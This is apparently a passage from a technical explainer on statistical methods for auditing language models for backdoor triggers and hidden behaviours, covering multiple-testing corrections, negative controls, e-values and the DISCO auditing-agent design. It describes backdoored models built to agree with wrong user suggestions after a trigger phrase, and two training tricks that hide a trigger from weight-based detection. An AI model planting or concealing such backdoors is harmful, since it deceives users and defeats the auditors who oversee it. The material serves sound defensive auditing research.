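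In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least ten points on the discovery set. One of these, a high density of entity phrases, passed an uncorrected test with a p-value of 0.008. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout. Besides the holdout check, a Benjamini–Hochberg correction would also have screened out this property, with an adjusted p-value of 0.28.

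### False reports and missed effects

Repantis and colleagues also ran Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 on their shuffled data, where every reported pattern is false, and applied the same holdout rule to both methods. The table shows how often each method selected or confirmed at least one property.

| Audit | Selected, Benjamini–Hochberg | Selected, JANUS | Confirmed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Confirmed, JANUS |
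|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

A rough calculation accounts for the 23%. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a lone property passes only if its lift exceeds every decoy's. If all 141 lifts came from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a real property 41/141, or 29%, of the time. With 1,000 decoys, a lone property can still pass if up to two decoys have higher lifts, and the same reasoning gives about 11%. Repantis and colleagues measured 9.8% with 1,000 decoys.

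The holdout rule reduces false reports but is not a significance test. In a holdout of 80 questions, half with the property, a harmless property has about a one-in-five chance of passing in the required direction. A retest at a corrected cut-off would be much stricter. The researchers warn that filtering a list through a holdout does not automatically preserve the list's false discovery rate.

On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 selected the same six properties as JANUS in the first audit and none in the others. Exact p-values are available for yes-or-no properties, so an auditor has little reason to prefer decoys here.

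JANUS had low power. In simulations, the researchers gave one property a real effect on a base error rate of 40% and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Simulated audit | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Effect needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

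The empty results on the two benchmarks therefore say little about moderate effects.

More data would not make small effects reportable, because the holdout rule requires an observed lift of at least 10 points, and the observed lift tends to get closer to the true lift as the holdout grows. By a normal approximation, a property with a true lift of 5 points passes the rule in the right direction about 33% of the time with 80 holdout questions, but only 5% of the time with 1,000. A property with a true lift of exactly 10 points passes about half the time at any holdout size.

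Larger effects do benefit from more data. For a true lift of δ above the minimum c, an error rate of p₀ without the property, and a share π of questions with it, Repantis and colleagues give the number of holdout questions needed as roughly

z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

where z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. A lift of 15 points needs about 276 questions and a lift of 12 points about 1,700, and the property must still pass the discovery stage. Like a minimum-effect null hypothesis, the rule deliberately ignores small effects, so the auditor should choose the minimum according to which effects matter.

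Independent confirmation requires new data, not another split of the same data. The researchers repeated the audits with 200 different splits, and long chains passed every time, but they treat this only as a check on sensitivity to the split.

### Negative controls

A retest on fresh outputs removes chance findings, but a biased judge or a faulty script will produce the same false trigger again. A negative control is a comparison known to have no true effect, so any effect that appears must come from chance or from the method.

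A trigger audit can use a clean model as a negative control, such as the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. The auditor tests the same candidate triggers with the same prompts on both models and scores the outputs with the same judge. If a phrase seems to raise misbehaviour equally in both, the phrase may be skewing the judge's scores, or it may really raise misbehaviour in the base model too. In either case, the result is not evidence that someone planted a trigger during fine-tuning.

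Auditors can also test meaningless conditions, such as the irrelevant phrases that help set a minimum effect. These should match the real candidates in length and position. But they can't verify a very strict cut-off. If none of 20 meaningless phrases passes, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 200 phrases the limit is 1.5%, still far above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.025%.

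Rahul and colleagues built data sets without combined effects, which serve as negative controls for a statistical test. Besides the usual rule, two published rules falsely flagged at least one combination in every data set. One compares each combination with the most privileged group, and the other checks whether adding a second identity moves the answers further than the first did alone.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) use negative controls to test whether models do better on published test questions because they have seen the wording before. They compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions. Rewriting alone can make a question harder, so they also wrote 60 mathematics problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, and rewrote those in the same way. Any accuracy gap between the original and rewritten control questions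 can't come from earlier exposure.

They subtract the control gap from the main gap and carry the uncertainty of both into the result. They also add an allowance, ρ, for the possibility that rewriting affects the two sets of questions differently. If the interval for the main gap runs from L to U and the interval for the control gap from L_C to U_C, the interval for the effect of exposure is

L − U_C − ρ to U − L_C + ρ

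The control sets were small compared with the 200 questions in each main audit, so the control gaps were uncertain and the final intervals were wide. Opoku and Banahene conclude that a control set should be at least as large as the audit sample, and estimate that 200 control questions would have roughly halved the width of the intervals. Treating the control gap as exact is not a solution, because it would have produced a positive finding for one of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, based on a gap of −8.8 points measured on 40 questions. With the uncertainty included, none of the ten was positive.

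They also check their scoring code by labelling one version of each control question as the "original" at random. Averaged over all possible labellings, the score gap between "originals" and rewrites must be exactly zero, so any other average means the code has a bug. The check can't show that real originals and rewrites are equally difficult.

Finding no differences in a changed model is weaker evidence against false positives than finding none in a negative control, such as comparing the original model with itself. Pope and colleagues tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter and found no differences in any of 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. They take this as a sign that their method does not produce false positives. But the training had changed the model, and the same method found about ten differences across 50 groups of prompts from another collection.

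### Shortlisting from a model's weights

An auditor with access to a model's weights may be able to carry out the first stage by ranking candidate triggers before running the model. They would then correct only for the candidates they choose to test. Because the ranking is fixed before any sampling, chance variation in the outputs can't affect it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary in this way. One of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

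The method subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's, then uses internal representations from the trusted base model to calculate how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens whatever the task; scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tuned models, which provide a negative control for every token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

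The method was fixed in advance, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two model families. Testing the outputs for all 49,152 tokens, using Fisher's test with a Bonferroni correction, would require at least 12 outputs per arm for each token, or nearly 1.2 million in total, and would cover only single tokens.

The auditor still has to find the whole phrase. If they try 50 phrases containing "ledger", m is 50 and the cut-off is 0.001. With ten outputs per arm, a backdoor that always works would pass this cut-off in 93% of audits if the model otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time.

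A token can rank high without being a working trigger, because the weights can keep traces of a backdoor that no longer works. In one of Khilar's models, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but a trigger token still ranked first. The method also initially flagged two of six clean models as backdoored, because their training had used a different learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none, but with only six models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

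A low rank is even weaker evidence that a token is harmless. Khilar built two attacks that hid the trigger from the ranking while the backdoor kept working every time. One left the early layers untrained and filled them with random noise, and the other penalised the trigger's score during training. The experiments covered only one artificial task and models with up to about half a billion parameters.

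An auditor can use such a ranking without relying on it entirely, by dividing the 5% allowance. Suppose five of the 200 candidates in the invented audit rank highly. The auditor splits half the allowance among those five, for a cut-off of 0.005 each, and the other half among the remaining 195, for a cut-off of 0.00013 each. The chance of any false trigger is still at most 5%. The top five get a cut-off 20 times Bonferroni's, while the others get about half of Bonferroni's, so the auditor can still find a trigger that the ranking missed.

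## Audits that invent candidates as they go

When an auditing agent proposes candidate triggers as it reads outputs, the number of candidates and the number of outputs for each depend on what it sees, so neither is known until it stops. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg assume that the auditor chose the set of hypotheses in advance, and ordinary p-values assume a planned number of outputs.

### Stopping when the result looks good

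Suppose an auditor collects outputs in batches, tests after each batch, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. A harmless candidate then has several chances to be wrongly flagged as a trigger. With an ideal one-sided test and equal batches, the chance of this is 5% with one test, 8% with two, 13% with five and 17% with ten. Among the 196 harmless candidates in the invented audit, testing up to five times would produce about 25 false triggers on average instead of 9.8. Fisher's test would produce fewer while the cell counts are small, because the actual false positive rate of each test is then below 5%.

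*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) traces the problem to the final sample size, which is random and depends on the data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, points out that the false positive rate can reach 100% if the sample can grow without limit. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates an experiment in which no attribute affected people's choices and the analyst checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave far too many false positives, while p-values designed for continuous monitoring kept the false positive rate below 5%.

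### Paying for each new candidate

An auditor who doesn't know m can still limit false triggers by deciding, before each test, how much of the error allowance to spend on it. LORD, short for "Levels based On Recent Discovery", does this for the false discovery rate. It starts with a small allowance W₀, spends part of it on every hypothesis, and earns more with each discovery. The cut-off for the t-th hypothesis is

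α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t−τ) over all earlier discoveries)

where α is the target false discovery rate, τ is the position of an earlier discovery, and the γs are fixed, shrinking numbers that add up to 1.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) builds this rule into software for automated research, so a program can't test a hypothesis without updating the allowance. With a 5% target and W₀ = 0.005, the first hypothesis needs a p-value of at most 0.00027. If it passes, the cut-off for the second rises to 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.048 still fails. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 5% gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%.

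LORD suits a search with regular discoveries. When triggers are rare, the allowance shrinks. With the same settings and no discoveries, the 200th candidate would need a p-value of about 0.000001, compared with 0.00025 under Bonferroni. LORD also decides on each hypothesis only once, so an agent can't return to a promising candidate for another batch.

### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that allows further batches. It is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet. The auditor stakes $1 against the null hypothesis, on terms that yield no profit on average if that hypothesis is true. A payout of $50 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis because, if it were true, the chance of a payout of $c or more would be at most 1/c.

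To convert a p-value into an e-value, the auditor chooses a number κ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data and calculates

E = κp^(κ−1)

If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of E is the area under this curve, which is 1. Under the null hypothesis, p-values from Fisher's test tend to be larger than uniformly distributed ones, which lowers the average. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p.

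| p-value | E-value (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 50 |

A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values and smaller e-values for ordinary ones. The auditor has to choose κ before seeing the p-value. For p = 0.0001, the best κ would give about 400, but Vovk and Wang warn that this maximum is not a valid e-value. Averaging over all values of κ is valid and gives 118.

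Converting a p-value to an e-value loses information. A p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, and the only general way to convert an e-value back, 1/E, gives a p-value of 0.02.

The auditor can multiply e-values from successive batches if the outputs in each batch are new and each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that came before. For e-values converted from p-values, *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) states that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the next p-value is x or less must be at most x, whatever the earlier results. The auditor may therefore decide whether to collect another batch after seeing the last one, but can't use the outputs that suggested a trigger condition as evidence for it.

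The product of p-values from independent batches is not itself a valid p-value. Two batches with p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but under the null hypothesis a product that small occurs 17% of the time.

The running product of e-values remains valid if the auditor stops early, because no stopping rule can raise a harmless candidate's expected product above 1. The chance that this product ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks it.

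### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduces e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. The auditor sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and reports the top k candidates.

The proof bounds the share of false triggers on the list. If the list has R entries, each has an e-value E of at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most qE/m. Each false trigger adds 1/R to the false share, so that share is at most the sum of qE/m over all harmless candidates. Each harmless E averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most q. Because the proof only adds up averages, the guarantee holds under any dependence between candidates, as Bonferroni's does. By contrast, *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that arbitrary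 dependence can inflate the error rate of ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg by a factor of up to about log m.

With 200 candidates and a 10% target, a lone trigger needs an e-value of 200/0.10 = 2,000 to be reported. Four triggers would each need 500. If one batch for a candidate gives p = 0.0001, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would report the candidate because p is below the first threshold of 0.0005, but the corresponding e-value is only 50. A second batch with the same p-value raises the candidate's e-value to 50 × 50 = 2,500, which exceeds the 2,000 needed.

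Real triggers rarely produce such batches. A typical result with ten outputs per arm is 6 against 1, which has a p-value of 0.029 and an e-value of 3.0. A lone trigger would need eight batches like this, or 80 outputs per arm. Even a batch of 10 against 0 has an e-value of only 215. But most of the 200 candidates are unpromising, and the auditor can abandon those after a batch or two.

Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that eBH is typically no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg if the e-values come from p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes eBH as conservative in practice, with a false discovery rate often far below its target. When the distribution of the e-values under the null hypothesis is known, Wang and Ramdas recover some power by "boosting" the e-values, or multiplying them by a constant before comparing them with the threshold. For one batch with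 κ = 0.5 in the example above, the constant is about 4.5, so a lone trigger needs an e-value of 444 instead of 2,000.

An auditor who knows the normal rate of misbehaviour can avoid p-values by using a likelihood ratio, which Wang and Ramdas point out is an e-value. To test a normal rate of 10% against a rate of 60%, the auditor multiplies the e-value by 6 for each output that misbehaves and by 0.4/0.9 for each one that doesn't. If six of ten outputs misbehave, the e-value is about 1,820. But if the normal rate is really 12%, a harmless candidate's e-value after ten outputs averages 2.9 instead of 1, and the excess grows with each further output. The auditor therefore needs a large control arm and should use a cautious upper limit for the normal rate.

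### How often auditing agents are wrong

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the false discovery rates of five kinds of auditing agent on five tasks. In the two text tasks, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes were shorter in English than in French more than 10% of the time (Word Count) and for contested topics on which more than a third of answers contained no hedging words (Hedging). In the three image tasks, it looked for prompts that produced cats of a certain colour, activities that the model depicted as right-handed, and patterns whose mirror image the model could or could not complete reliably.

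The researchers ran Word Count with agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had 400 to 900 queries, depending on the task. None of the five kinds of agent ran a statistical test.

The researchers had no answer key, so they judged each finding by whether it replicated. A verifying agent wrote 100 new queries from the text of the hypothesis and tested the answers. A finding counted as a true discovery if the p-value was at most 0.05.

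They preferred the Storey estimator for the false discovery rate. False findings should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should exceed 0.5, while real effects rarely produce a p-value that high. Doubling the number of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates how many are false. If two of eight findings have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is four false findings, a false discovery rate of 50%. Unlike a 0.05 cut-off, this method doesn't count every small effect that fails to replicate as false.

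The Storey estimator overcounts false findings when a claim is the opposite of the truth. The claim's p-value is then nearly always close to 1, so the estimator counts it as two false findings. In the Hedging task, for agents that simply asked the target about itself, the estimated share of false findings was 100%, while 81% of the findings failed to replicate. Averaged over tasks, the Storey estimate and the replication failure rate mostly agree.

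| Agent's method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images | With eBH, text | With eBH, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the target to describe its own behaviour | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Spreads queries evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Samples fewer categories repeatedly | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Writes adversarial queries, adapting to the answers | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
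| Keeps a research log and adapts to it | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

Madras and colleagues summarise the uncorrected rates as 40% to 95%, but the range is wider for individual tasks. The adversarial agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 8% on Word Count, while several agents reached 100% on other tasks. One false claim was that an image model correctly completed fewer than 90% of half-hidden Chinese characters. In replication, it correctly completed 95 of 100.

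The researchers added eBH by giving each agent half its queries for exploration and using the other half to test its list of hypotheses on new outputs. This greatly reduced the false discovery rate but also cut true discoveries by 36% on average. In the Handedness task, agents that relied on the target's own description still had a false discovery rate of 29%, above the intended 10%. The researchers suspect that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. A correction is valid only if the test and the reported claim concern the same thing, which is hard to ensure when an agent can write any sentence as a hypothesis.

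### Why the number of candidates must not depend on luck

The proof of eBH assumes that m, the number of candidates, is fixed. If the agent can see its e-values and decide when to stop proposing candidates, m will tend to be small when a harmless candidate has a large e-value.

Suppose every candidate is harmless, and the k-th candidate's e-value is 10k with probability 1/(10k) and zero otherwise. Each e-value is valid because its average is 1. The agent stops at the first nonzero e-value. With k candidates tested and a 10% target, a lone candidate needs an e-value of at least 10k to be reported, so the agent always reports the one it stopped at. If the agent can test up to 30 candidates, it will report a false trigger in about a third of its audits.

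An auditor who doesn't know how many candidates the agent will invent can set m in advance to the largest number the budget allows. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows at most 30 candidates, and any that the agent never tests count as having an e-value of zero. But if the agent tests only 15 candidates, setting m to 30 makes every threshold twice as high as m = 15 would.

### DISCO

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It restricts what the agent can learn from the outputs while it searches. In the main version, each round has these steps:

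1. An agent with a cleared history chooses an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how many batches each has had, and coarse labels such as "moderate evidence", but no outputs and no exact e-values.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent specifies the statistical test and the baseline rate before collecting any outputs. Later batches must use the same test.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of queries. It sees the hypothesis and the queries already used for it, but no results.
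4. The target model answers, a rater labels the answers, and the test produces a p-value. DISCO converts this to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running product.
5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis if the product reaches a preset ceiling or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches. The agent can't query a frozen hypothesis again.

The experiments used a ceiling of 50 and a maximum of three batches. The agents also abandoned any hypothesis whose product fell below 0.99. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH to every hypothesis tested, including the abandoned ones. With 15 tested hypotheses and a 10% false discovery rate target, eBH without boosting would require an e-value of at least 150 for a single discovery, or at least 50 for each of three.

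The guarantee treats two cases separately. If no harmless hypothesis reaches the ceiling, the coarse labels are all that connects a harmless hypothesis's results to the agent's later choices. Given those labels, the number of hypotheses tells nothing more about its exact e-value, and a version of the usual proof works. If a harmless hypothesis does reach the ceiling, the proof assumes the worst and counts the whole list as false. Together these give

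FDR ≤ α × E_A + K × P_H

Here K is the largest possible number of hypotheses, and P_H is the chance that a harmless hypothesis reaches the ceiling. E_A is the average final product for a harmless hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, taken at whichever permitted number of batches makes that average largest. The researchers estimate P_H and E_A by simulation. With α = 0.05, κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200 and K = 30, E_A is about 1 and P_H is 0.00006, so the limit is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, the limit is about 12%, or 6.8% by a tighter calculation. To guarantee 5%, DISCO runs eBH at a suitably lower level.

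The experiments used another version of the guarantee, calculated after each run. It limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no harmless hypothesis reached the ceiling. That condition should hold in at least 95.9% of runs on the text tasks and 97.7% on the image tasks. If the remaining 4.1% of text runs produced entirely false lists, the overall rate could reach about 14%.

Besides the freezing rule and the coarse labels, the proof assumes that each answer depends only on the current query, which holds for a fixed model without memory. It also requires a known distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis. The researchers made their p-values uniform by adding a random draw to each, so a borderline finding can depend partly on that draw.

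### What DISCO gained

DISCO found more true behaviours than the other methods with a guarantee. The table gives the average number of discoveries per run that replicated.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Research-log agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Batch-by-batch search, m set in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Report any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

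The measured false discovery rate was about 1% or less for each of the last three methods. Hiding the outputs from the agent didn't seem to hurt its search. On the text tasks, the version with three coarse labels averaged 8.9 true discoveries, compared with 5.3 for a version that showed the agent the outputs and exact e-values but had a weaker guarantee. On the image tasks, the two were about equal.

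On the mirror-image task, where the budget allowed only eight batches, DISCO did little better than the search with m set in advance, averaging 1.05 true discoveries compared with 1.0.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution in applying these results to a search for rare triggers. Reporting every hypothesis that reaches 10 limits the chance of error for each hypothesis to 10% but does not correct for the number of hypotheses. It worked here because the agents proposed many true hypotheses. When Madras and colleagues simulated a search with few real effects, the same rule exceeded its target false discovery rate, while DISCO stayed within it. In the invented audit, the rule could admit up to 19.6 false triggers on average.

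Many of the discoveries are also weaker claims than "this condition is a trigger". In Word Count, the test compared each type of dish with a fixed baseline of 10%, not with other dishes. If English recipes were shorter 30% of the time regardless of the dish, every type of dish would count as a true discovery. In the Handedness task, DISCO averaged 13 true discoveries from 20 batches, and some of these may restate one general preference for right hands. An auditor looking for triggers needs a control arm for each hypothesis. The system allows this because its tools include Fisher's and McNemar's tests.

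Madras and colleagues also warn that a finding may not hold beyond one way of generating prompts. The verifying agent used the same underlying model as the discovering agent, so the two may have written similar queries. If so, a behaviour that appears only in that style of query would replicate every time.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

A simpler approach is two-stage testing in which the agent does the screening. The agent can explore in any way, read every output and stop at any time. It then commits to a list of candidates, and the auditor runs a fixed test on fresh outputs, correcting only for the candidates on the list.

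The agents with eBH in the study did this, but part of their loss came from eBH itself. With a list of eight hypotheses and a 10% target, a lone finding needs a p-value of at most about 0.0009 under boosted eBH with κ = 0.5, and at most 0.0125 under ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg. The ordinary procedure would have been valid, because each hypothesis had its own new outputs and the p-values were therefore independent once the list was fixed. Madras and colleagues did not compare DISCO with the ordinary procedure, so it is unknown how much of DISCO's advantage would remain.

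Suppose the agent in the hypothetical audit explores and then submits ten candidates. Testing each with 40 fresh outputs per arm takes 800 outputs, and the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.005. A real trigger on the list would pass more than 90% of the time, but the agent has to find it first, which is harder.

E-values are more useful when queries are scarce and the auditor can't predict how many each candidate will need. DISCO counts every batch as evidence and runs more queries on promising hypotheses, whereas a fixed test discards the exploratory outputs and gives every candidate the same number of queries. In most trigger audits, fresh outputs are easy to generate, so the fixed test seems the better choice. It is easier to explain and check, and lets the agent notice oddities in the outputs that nobody thought to label.

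The weak point of this method is the separation between the exploration and testing stages. Sargsyan advises against relying on instructions to keep them separate, and runs the exploratory code in an environment without the validation files. An auditor can also wait to generate the test prompts until the agent has submitted its list of candidates, so that the agent cannot see them early. The auditor must also correct for repeated rounds of exploring and testing. The first round can have an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time, which keeps the total below 5% however many rounds there are.
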